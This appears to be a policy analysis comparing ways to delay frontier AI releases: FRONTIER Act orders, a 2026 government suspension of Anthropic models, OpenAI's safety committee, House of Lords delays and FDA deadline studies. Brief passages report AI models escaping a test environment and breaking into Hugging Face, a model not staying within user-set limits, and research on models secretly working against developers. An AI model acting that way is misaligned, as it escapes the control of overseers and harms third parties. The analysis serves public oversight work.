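Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act creates two kinds of order. A *provisional order* stops a model quickly, on preliminary evidence. A *final order* can replace it after the developer has had a chance to object. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce learns of the conflicting scores in the invented case and serves a provisional order on the developer on 9 March:

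| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 12 March | Last day for the Secretary to send a copy to committees in Congress |
| 19 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 18 April | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on 19 March |
| 22 April | Last day for the Secretary to issue a final order |
| 23 April | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
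| 21 July | A final order issued on 22 April lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 19 October | A first renewal of the full 90 days lapses |

Before issuing the provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it respond or fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing and give the developer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

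The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer requests a hearing, the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The order then lapses seven days after the decision or on day 45, whichever comes first. A developer that requested a hearing on 10 March would have a decision by 9 April, and the provisional order would end by 16 April. The request also prevents the Secretary from issuing an early final order, which would otherwise be possible from 20 March.

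If the Secretary doesn't decide in time, the developer benefits. The Secretary can't issue a final order while a hearing request is undecided, so the provisional order would lapse on 23 April and the model could go on sale. The Secretary couldn't serve a new provisional order on 24 April based on the same two scores, because a second one against substantially the same activity needs materially different facts. This requirement closes the loophole in the invented company's own rules.

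To issue a final order, the Secretary must find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and give the factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, staff must apply them first. The order lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time, but the US House of Representatives bill does not limit the number of renewals.

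The Secretary could keep a model off the market for years by renewing the order every 90 days. Unlike an FDA clinical hold, the order expires unless it is renewed. Each renewal requires new findings, and how much this protects a developer depends on the quality of those findings. If officials reissued the old findings with a new date, only a court could enforce the requirement.

The developer may also ask the Secretary to lift the order early, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The bill doesn't provide for a missed deadline, so the order would presumably stay in force until its next expiry date. The Secretary has to lift the order once the developer meets the conditions in it or the imminent risk has gone.

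Going to court is harder than in a merger case. The developer generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order follows. It must then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline to rule. The model stays suspended in the meantime unless the judge decides otherwise, and the judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. At the earlier hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, also decides the case.

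If releasing a model counts as speech, this arrangement would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*, which requires the censor to go to court promptly. The bill does let courts hear claims that the section itself is unconstitutional. A developer might bring such a claim in the first week rather than break the order, since a violation could cost up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison.

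### Why this is not a routine check

Section 8 requires an *imminent catastrophic risk*, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The test for catastrophic risk is almost the same as in California's SB 53, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

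On a literal reading, the risk must be present or close, but the disaster itself could be some way off. A Secretary might argue that a model able to help amateurs attack a power grid is a present risk from the day of its release, even if nobody is planning an attack. A developer would answer that this makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless. The courts would have to decide, and until they did, neither side would know how much power the section gives.

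The conflicting scores would be weak evidence under either reading. They might justify a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. But by 22 April the Secretary would have to find that the model could contribute to a disaster of the required size, and one unexplained test result would do little to show that. The power therefore suits a danger that officials already understand fairly well, while a safety committee's hold is meant for the earlier stage, when nobody yet knows which score is right.

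Section 8 also has no waiting period and does not require anyone to examine a model before launch. Other parts of the bill would inform the government through yearly audits of large developers and assessments of the very largest by licensed outside organisations, but the Secretary might still first hear of a problem after the release. The advantage is that models nobody is worried about are not delayed, and the government doesn't need enough testers to review every launch.

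The order can go beyond banning public release to cover a developer's internal use or further development of a model, or it can apply only to certain customers and uses. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. This coverage partly answers the objection that AI models change too easily for drug-style regulation. The order does not stop strangers from using published weights they have already copied, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

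### Two models restricted without a published clock

Anthropic received a directive imposing export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality immediately.

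The government cited its national security powers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, but that the company understood that officials believed they knew of a bypass method. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it could restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. He wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with the government on standards for security assessments.

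The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some accounts therefore give 18 days, which is how long the controls lasted, and others give 19, which is how long most customers were without the models.

Both numbers are well below the 45 days of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, so the Act would not necessarily have brought the models back sooner. It would have given Anthropic a written basis for the order, conditions for lifting it, a hearing and a latest end date. Anthropic and its customers had no end date to plan around during the actual suspension.

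The FRONTIER Act also says that no federal official, including the President, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through section 8. Whether that would have prevented the June directive depends on the government's reasons. If officials had cited a lesser danger or a foreign policy aim, they could have argued that the rule did not apply. The letter gave so little detail that it is hard to say which side would have won.

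*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6, then its latest model, to vetted partners. The restricted rollout lasted about two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Both accounts are secondhand, so the dates are less certain than in Anthropic's case. The request went further than OpenAI's own blueprint, in which the government's evaluators may only recommend changes.

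Both restrictions came before the executive order's framework was due on 1 August. They show how the government acted without an agreed procedure, but reveal little about how the finished framework works. De Mooy thinks the companies complied because resisting would have hurt them more than complying. That seems likely for OpenAI, which had seen what happened to Anthropic a few weeks earlier, but she is inferring their motives, and OpenAI may also have agreed that the model needed a cautious start.

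### Whether review should be compulsory and public

The main argument for compulsory review is that the developers who most need review can decline a voluntary one, whether because they fear a bad result or because they are racing a competitor to launch. Each company that does take part also loses up to 30 days to those that don't. OpenAI argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

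A statute could also protect developers better than a voluntary system. An executive order generally can't create new mandatory duties or penalties, so De Mooy expects the government to rely on incentives, such as letting companies advertise that their models passed the review. Informal pressure has no deadline and gives a developer no decision to appeal. The FRONTIER Act gives the government more formal power than the executive order does, but also puts a time limit on that power.

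Critics of mandatory rules suspect that large companies want them to keep out smaller rivals. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's plan, under which a growing company would face the cost of audits and evaluations just as it reached the frontier.

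But a secret voluntary system can favour large companies too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the companies that had read the White House framework were the big ones, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework. A company that knows the tests and the timetable can plan its launch around them, which its smaller competitors can't do. The executive order also assumes that a model goes to trusted partners first, a stage that developers who publish weights may not have.

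The review could also be misused against companies in conflict with the administration. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) reports that Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned of such "potential weaponization." The court ruling that the Defense Department had retaliated against Anthropic makes this fear credible. It does not prove that the June directive had the same motive, since the directive came from a different department and officials may have had a real security concern.

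De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking abilities before release, as it has long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Her complaint is about the procedure. She wants a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. Each review would end in one of five ways:

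- The developer may proceed.
- The developer may proceed on certain conditions.
- The developer may release the model to a limited group.
- The release waits for a fixed time while reviewers gather more evidence.
- The government restricts the model under a named legal power.

The fourth result would suit the invented case well because it delays the launch without faulting the developer. De Mooy also wants written reasons, a right of appeal to another authority, and yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed and how long the reviews took.

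The government has a fair reason to keep some of this secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses officials worry about. De Mooy responds that, under export rules, the government has for decades kept such methods classified while publishing the thresholds, such as encryption key length, that companies use to tell whether the rules apply. The review period is even easier to disclose, because knowing when the 30 days begin or what happens on day 31 wouldn't help attackers. Developers need both facts to plan a launch.

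### The position in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by November. Baker Botts reported at the end of October that the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and that Trump preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the voluntary accord of 29 September as a turn away from the government scrutiny that the June order had set up. However, the accord did not repeal the order, and the two can coexist.

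On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set dates for the companies' commitments: 31 December for the internal teams and outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. None of these commitments requires a company to wait for the government before releasing a model.

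## A hold placed by a company's own safety committee

A safety committee inside a developer can question the engineers who ran a test, and it can stop a launch without being bound by the First Amendment limits on government. But its members usually depend on the company whose launch they are delaying. If its hold expires and the launch is approved by default, the committee has no further recourse, whereas the agencies that review mergers can go to court and CFIUS can go to the President.

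OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, set up in May 2024, is the best-documented committee of this kind. It has the power to stop a release, and there is no stated limit on how long the hold can last, so on paper it has a veto.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a large business. In 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments, several of which concern the company's safety committee.

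The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. In the invented case, such a committee could stop the March launch even if both test scores were below the company's limit. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Delaware's terms are nearly the same, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

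The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend board meetings. When members decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

The memorandum doesn't specify how long a stop may last, how many votes it takes, or whether the committee must give reasons. OpenAI (2025) earlier described the committee as having "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", so the end of a delay depends on a condition instead of a date. The rules may be in the approval contract or in the board resolution of September 2024 that set out the committee's powers, but OpenAI has published neither. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, asks OpenAI to release the resolution and the relevant wording of the contract.

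These powers are harder to remove than a rule in a company's own safety framework. The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. But the only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, so a committee member who thought the company was ignoring a stop would probably have to persuade one of them to act.

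### Two formal requests for delay

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2025 he said the committee could request a delay until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

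In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." He said the committee had delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted.

The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Two formal requests in two years could mean the company fixes most problems before the committee has to vote, or that the members are reluctant to use their power. The company's lack of resistance is just as hard to interpret, since a company has little reason to resist a delay that does it no harm.

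Kolter's testimony weakens an early criticism from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen. When the attorneys general announced their terms, Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to LAist. The two requests are slight evidence for Bartlett's view.

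OpenAI's public explanations for its best-known delays of 2026 do not show whether its safety committee asked for them. In August the company slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. It said that its preparedness framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits users set. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports the explanation given by the company's head of safety systems.

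In July 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was the most serious incident of the year, and a hold on release would not have prevented it. The committee also oversees safety during development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

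### Whether delay is worth having

If the committee in the invented case confirms the danger on 7 April and the board does nothing, the hold will only have delayed the release of a dangerous model by a month. It may even have made things worse, because the company could tell customers that its safety committee had examined the model for 30 days, and many people would take that as approval. A statute should forbid developers to describe an expired hold as clearance.

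Still, delay can change the result in two ways. It gives the testing team time to find out what is wrong. This helps only if the company cares about the findings, but most companies would rather fix a known flaw than release a model with it. If the delay hurts the company, the committee can also bargain, because a developer that wants to launch on time may add a safeguard in return for an early end to the hold.

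A time-limited hold would be weaker than the power OpenAI's committee already has. But developers that would never accept a veto might accept a hold, and committee members might use it more readily, since a mistaken hold would delay a release by weeks while a mistaken veto could end a product. Nobody has tested this on AI companies. The closest example with a long record of a body that can delay but not refuse comes from the British Parliament.

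### How the House of Lords delays a bill

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Until 1911 it could reject any bill that the elected House of Commons had passed. For most bills, the Parliament Act of that year replaced this veto with a power to delay. A bill could now become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed it in three successive yearly sessions, over at least two years. A second Parliament Act, in 1949, cut this to two sessions and one year. The Lords can delay a bill for only one month if it deals solely with taxes or public spending. They kept their full veto over any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, which stops a government from using its majority to postpone an election.

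The year runs from a bill's second reading, its first main debate in the Commons, to the day the Commons passes it again in the next session, so much of the year may have gone by the time the Lords object. In November 1998, the Lords refused to accept a new voting system for European elections. The Commons had held the bill's second reading a year earlier, so the government reintroduced it at once, and it became law in January 1999 after a delay of about two months.

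Between 1911 and 2025, only seven bills became law without the Lords' consent:

| Act | What it did |
|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Gave Ireland its own parliament |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Shortened the Lords' delaying power |
| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allowed British trials for killings in Nazi-held territory |
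| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduced voting by party list |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Set an equal age of consent for gay men |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting wild mammals with dogs |

The number is small partly because the Lords have followed a convention since 1945 of not voting down bills the governing party promised in its election manifesto, and partly because the two chambers usually settle their differences first. Some of those settlements are evidence that delay has bargaining value.

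### When the threat of delay worked

In 2008 the British government wanted to let police hold terrorism suspects for 42 days without charge. The Commons approved this by nine votes. In October the Lords rejected it by 309 to 118, and the government dropped the proposal the same day. It could have tried to force the bill through in the next session, but the delay mattered because the government's own support was weak. With a majority of nine, it might have lost the second vote in the Commons.

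A short delay can be enough to win a concession if the other side has a deadline. In March 2005 the British government needed a new law on terrorism suspects within days, because its existing powers were about to expire. The Lords wanted the new law to expire after a year. The Lords and the Commons sent the bill back and forth in a sitting of more than 30 hours, until the government promised to give Parliament a chance to revise the law the following year. The Lords did not get their expiry date, but they got more than they could have expected if the government had had a year to pass the law.

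The closest parallel to a safety hold came in October 2015, when the House of Lords declined to approve cuts to tax credits, a benefit for low-paid workers, until the government had responded to independent research on who would lose money. The Parliament Acts did not apply because the cuts were in regulations, not a bill. The government abandoned the cuts a month later. The Lords' vote was only part of the reason, since many of the government's own MPs also disliked the policy and better economic forecasts had made dropping it easier to afford.

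Russell and Sciara (2008) studied a larger set of cases in *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* and found that governments accepted about four in ten of the defeats the Lords inflicted on them in the years after 1999. The figure doesn't distinguish fear of delay from persuasion, since a minister may accept an amendment because it improves the bill. It also excludes concessions that ministers make before a vote to avoid losing it.

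Delay doesn't always achieve anything. Before the Hunting Act passed, the Commons offered to postpone the ban until July 2006. Opponents held out for a longer delay, the two chambers could not agree on a date, and the ban took effect in February 2005.

### How far the comparison goes

A month's delay may harm an AI developer more than a year's delay harms a government, because a rival may launch first. In that respect, the committee is in a similar position to the House of Lords in March 2005.

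The Lords have other advantages that a committee lacks. They debate in public, so voters and MPs hear their reasons. Most members hold their seats for life, and ministers can't dismiss them over how they vote. But they can still be outnumbered. They passed the 1911 Act only after the government revealed that the King would create enough new members to outvote them. A company could similarly add friendly members to its committee. The California memorandum requires a warning about changes to the committee's authority, but does not clearly cover changes in membership.

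Using the power can also put it at risk. After the Lords defeated the government on tax credits, ministers commissioned a review, which recommended removing the Lords' veto over regulations. The government dropped the idea a year later. A developer annoyed by a hold could rewrite its committee's rules much faster, which is the main reason to put those rules in a statute.

Under the Parliament Acts, a delayed bill becomes law after the year is over only if the Commons passes it again. The invented company's rules have no such step. A statute on AI could add one by requiring the developer's chief executive to read the committee's findings and then approve the release a second time, in writing. This would take an hour and would not give the committee a veto, but the executive would have to take responsibility for the launch instead of just letting the hold run out.

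### Test results before the clock starts

The bill on European elections shows the problem with starting a delay before the reviewer has the file. A statute should start the committee's time limit only when the committee receives a complete notice, including the records behind the test results and access to the model. It should also bar the launch until then. Otherwise, the developer could release the model while the committee waited for the file.

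Under the California memorandum, OpenAI's committee chair receives the information the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else the board receives on safety. If managers don't tell the board about a failed test or an escaped model, the memorandum gives the chair no separate right to hear of it. A statute should therefore list what the developer must send, including safety incidents during training as well as final test scores.

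OpenAI must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as moving its headquarters out of the state. A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed. The memorandum sets no such notice period for model launches.

A committee that wanted to obstruct could keep asking for one more document so that the clock never started. Kolter's testimony suggests that requests for information already delay models more often than formal requests do. The statute can limit this by fixing the list of required documents in advance and giving the committee a few working days to say what is missing. If the committee says nothing in that time, the clock starts. The committee could still ask for more during the hold, but those requests would not postpone the end date.

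### Letting a minority begin a hold

The invented company requires a majority to impose a hold. On a committee of four, the size of OpenAI's in November 2025, a majority is three, so two members who saw a danger could not impose a hold on their own. Every member of OpenAI's committee except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If that committee decided by majority, stopping a release required the votes of at least two people who also helped run the business.

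Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors on the nonprofit's board had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six run banks that buy OpenAI's products. The rule that directors consider only the mission may restrain them, but nobody can check what a director considered when voting.

Four of the US Supreme Court's nine justices can decide to hear a case, although it takes five to win one. A safety committee could use a similar rule for starting a hold, because that decision commits the committee to examining a question without settling the answer. Two members of a five-member committee could begin a hold, and a majority would have to vote to continue it beyond the first week or so.

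The risk of obstruction is greatest with this kind of hold. A member with a grudge or money in a competitor could stop every launch, and so could a member acting in good faith. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He described his aim as helping with expertise and did not say that he would vote to stop releases, but someone with the same opinion might find grounds to hold almost any frontier model.

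If a hold requires two members instead of one, a lone objector can't delay a release. Members with a stake in a competitor should not vote, and the statute should let a minority start only one hold on each model. Two determined members could still delay each release by about a week, which matters in a close race. A developer that can't accept the delay could send the committee its test results a week earlier.

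### Written grounds

The committee should have to write down which test result or incident led to the hold, why it matters, and what evidence would resolve it. Otherwise, it could change its reasons each time the developer addressed them. In the invented case, the committee can do this in three sentences, saying that the two scores conflict, that the higher one exceeds the company's limit, and that it wants to know why the second run scored lower. The hold should end early if the testing team answers that question.

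Written reasons also make it harder for the company to ignore the committee after the hold expires. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. A spokesman replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled. What the company knew is likely to matter in any such case, and a signed warning from its own committee would be strong evidence of that knowledge. Releasing a model despite such a warning would therefore carry legal as well as technical risk.

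That same risk gives managers a reason to discourage the committee from writing anything down, or to have lawyers make each sentence vague. Obstructive members could write grounds so broad that no evidence would satisfy them. Requiring the committee to name a specific result and a specific question addresses both problems fairly well, because a vague document would not start a hold. The expiry date limits the damage if a question turns out to have no answer.

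The committee could send its full reasons for the hold to the board and to a regulator, and publish a version without trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. OpenAI has already accepted a workable rule on what to leave out. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company may ask Apollo Research, an outside testing group, to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

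### Staff who can run tests

A committee that can't run its own tests has to rely on the team whose launch it has delayed. That team knows the model best but also wants the hold to end. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff of its own for overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

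The nonprofit may have the right to more help. Under the California memorandum, the company must lend it staff and other resources free of charge if the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement. OpenAI has not disclosed what the company has provided. Borrowed employees would also have to return to their old managers after the hold, so a statute should let the committee hire its own testers or choose outside ones.

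Outside testers are available. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and promised them "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this access appears much narrower than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. The groups' agreements are with the company, not with its safety committee.

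Apollo is studying whether models might secretly work against their developers, a far broader question than why one test gave two different scores. Its assessment will take six people four months, too long for a 30-day hold. Two or three testers who already knew the company's systems could rerun the hacking test in days. If they had to apply for access after the hold began, they might spend most of the hold waiting.

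A permanent testing staff could end up obstructing releases, because testers are trained to find problems and will find another if they look for long enough. During a hold, they should therefore work only on the question in the written grounds. If they find a different and serious danger, the committee would have to vote again and state new grounds. Permanent testers also benefit the developer, because a committee that has them can end a mistaken hold within a week, while one without them may have to let it run to the last day.

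## How deadlines and release dates affect decisions

In the invented case, the safety committee has until 8 April, when its hold ends, to find out which test score to believe. The company's managers and engineers had planned to launch the model on 16 March, and they may lose customers with each day of delay. The committee could miss a danger if it runs short of time, and the managers and engineers have a reason to stop looking for one once the launch is late.

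Once a hold begins, the committee's deadline and the launch date tend to merge, because the company will probably reschedule its launch for the day the hold ends. The committee's last days of work will then also be the last days before the launch. The two pressures still need to be considered separately, because the evidence about them differs so much in quality. Researchers have studied reviewers' deadlines with data on hundreds of drugs, while the evidence on launch dates comes mostly from leaks and company announcements.

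### The FDA's deadlines for approving drugs

After testing a new drug in human trials, a company must apply to the FDA for approval to sell it. The FDA's review of this application is separate from the 30-day review before the first trial and takes much longer. In the two decades before 1992, this longer review had no time limit, and critics complained more about how slowly the FDA approved drugs than about the drugs it rejected.

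Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which either treat diseases that have no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing drugs. For other drugs it was 12 months, shortened to ten in 1997.

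If the FDA misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. No law requires the agency to be on time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but missing its goals could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once an application is late, it no longer counts towards the yearly goal, so reviewers have less reason to hurry. Tying fees to deadlines did make reviews faster, cutting the average from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

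### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published a study of these deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged their data in the same journal, and Carpenter's team issued a correction.

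In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied a longer period than Carpenter's earlier work had covered. They first checked whether the deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting in each month of the review. Under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four. By month eight, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its month-six level. Before the deadlines existed, approval had been less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

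In 1997, the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten. The peak in approvals also moved from month 12 to month ten, although the drop after month ten was too small to rule out chance.

The team then tracked what happened to 337 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with those approved at any other time. The odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.27 times as high for the deadline group, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Safety alerts were also more common in the deadline group. Manufacturers were somewhat more likely to stop selling a particular form of a drug in that group, but that difference could easily be chance.

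These effects are large, but because few drugs are withdrawn, their size is much less certain than their direction. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and from about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings.

The link between late approval and later problems held when the team adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience with earlier drugs. It also held when they repeated the analysis on groups of drugs matched as closely as possible. The estimates varied, but none showed the deadline group to be significantly safer.

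### What reviewers skip when time is short

A drug's danger depends partly on how doctors use it. When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves particular doses, uses and warnings, and a hurried reviewer can set the dose too high or overlook a dangerous combination with another medicine. Reviewers do much of this work at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors found that the deadlines encouraged a rush to finish drug labels and made it harder to consult outside advisers.

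Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this account. The FDA was less likely to bring a drug before an advisory committee once the deadlines applied. Drugs approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely than other drugs to have gone before a committee, though this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses.

The last steps before an AI release may be vulnerable in the same way. On 7 April, the committee in the invented case might know that the higher score was right but still be arguing about which customers should get access, which safeguards to turn on, and what to tell the public.

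Reviewers' incentives also favor meeting deadlines. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, but the harm from a poor decision takes years to emerge, and by then the reviewer may have another job. Among the drugs in a later study of approvals from 2001 to 2010, the median time from approval to the first safety problem was 4.2 years, according to Healio (2017).

### Two studies with different answers

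Two studies published in 2017 looked again at approvals near the deadline. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues) came from FDA staff. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues) appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*.

| | Schick and colleagues | Downing and colleagues |
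|---|---|---|
| Products | 219 small-molecule drugs, submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010 |
| Safety problems counted | Withdrawals and new boxed warnings | Withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications |
| Number found | 11 drugs withdrawn, 30 with new boxed warnings | 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications |
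| Approvals near the deadline | No link with later problems | 1.90 times the rate of problems (plausible range 1.19 to 3.05) |

The studies may disagree partly because they included different kinds of events. The FDA study included so few withdrawals and warnings that it could have missed a moderate effect. The *JAMA* study included about three times as many events, but nearly half were safety communications, which can concern less serious problems.

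The FDA team had the advantage of the agency's internal records. It also had an interest in the result, since a link between deadlines and harm would reflect badly on its employer. One member, Clark Nardinelli, had been among the officials who challenged the 2008 study. The team's interest and Nardinelli's earlier role are reasons to read the paper carefully, but they don't make its result wrong.

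*FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the team concluded reviewers could not have detected these problems from the information they had before approval. If so, another month with the same file would not have helped them. The same could be true of an AI model whose dangerous behaviour appears only when millions of people use it. More time helps when reviewers can use it to get new evidence, such as a third run of the hacking test.

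*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, an earlier paper by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, including Nardinelli, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how many later received a boxed warning. This is good evidence that the law didn't make new drugs much more dangerous overall. It is weaker evidence about haste, because the law brought in money as well as deadlines. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the extra reviewers may have offset some of the effect of rushing. A law that gave reviewers of AI models a deadline but no budget would not have this benefit.

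### December and the end of the month

Officials also seem to hurry before dates that no rule has set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined 3,312 approved drug applications in the United States and 4,871 drug approvals in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December had 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose towards the end of each month. In the United States, the last ten days had 45.5% more approvals than the other parts of the month.

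The official review deadlines can't easily explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, so a push to improve those figures would produce a peak in September, when the fiscal year ends. Holidays fit the data better. American approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian approvals in the week before the Lunar New Year, but neither rise appears in the other region. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials finish pending work before a break.

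The drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The difference was similar in the United States and the European Union, although the American figure falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. For drugs approved at the end of any month, the difference was similar in the United States but only about 8% in Europe. Busier Decembers seemed to be worse, as each drug approved that month drew about 10% more reports in the American data when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher.

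Counts of reports are a crude measure of safety because a popular drug will generate more reports than a dangerous drug that few people take. The team adjusted for how widely Americans used each drug and still found the difference.

### Haste, or harder cases

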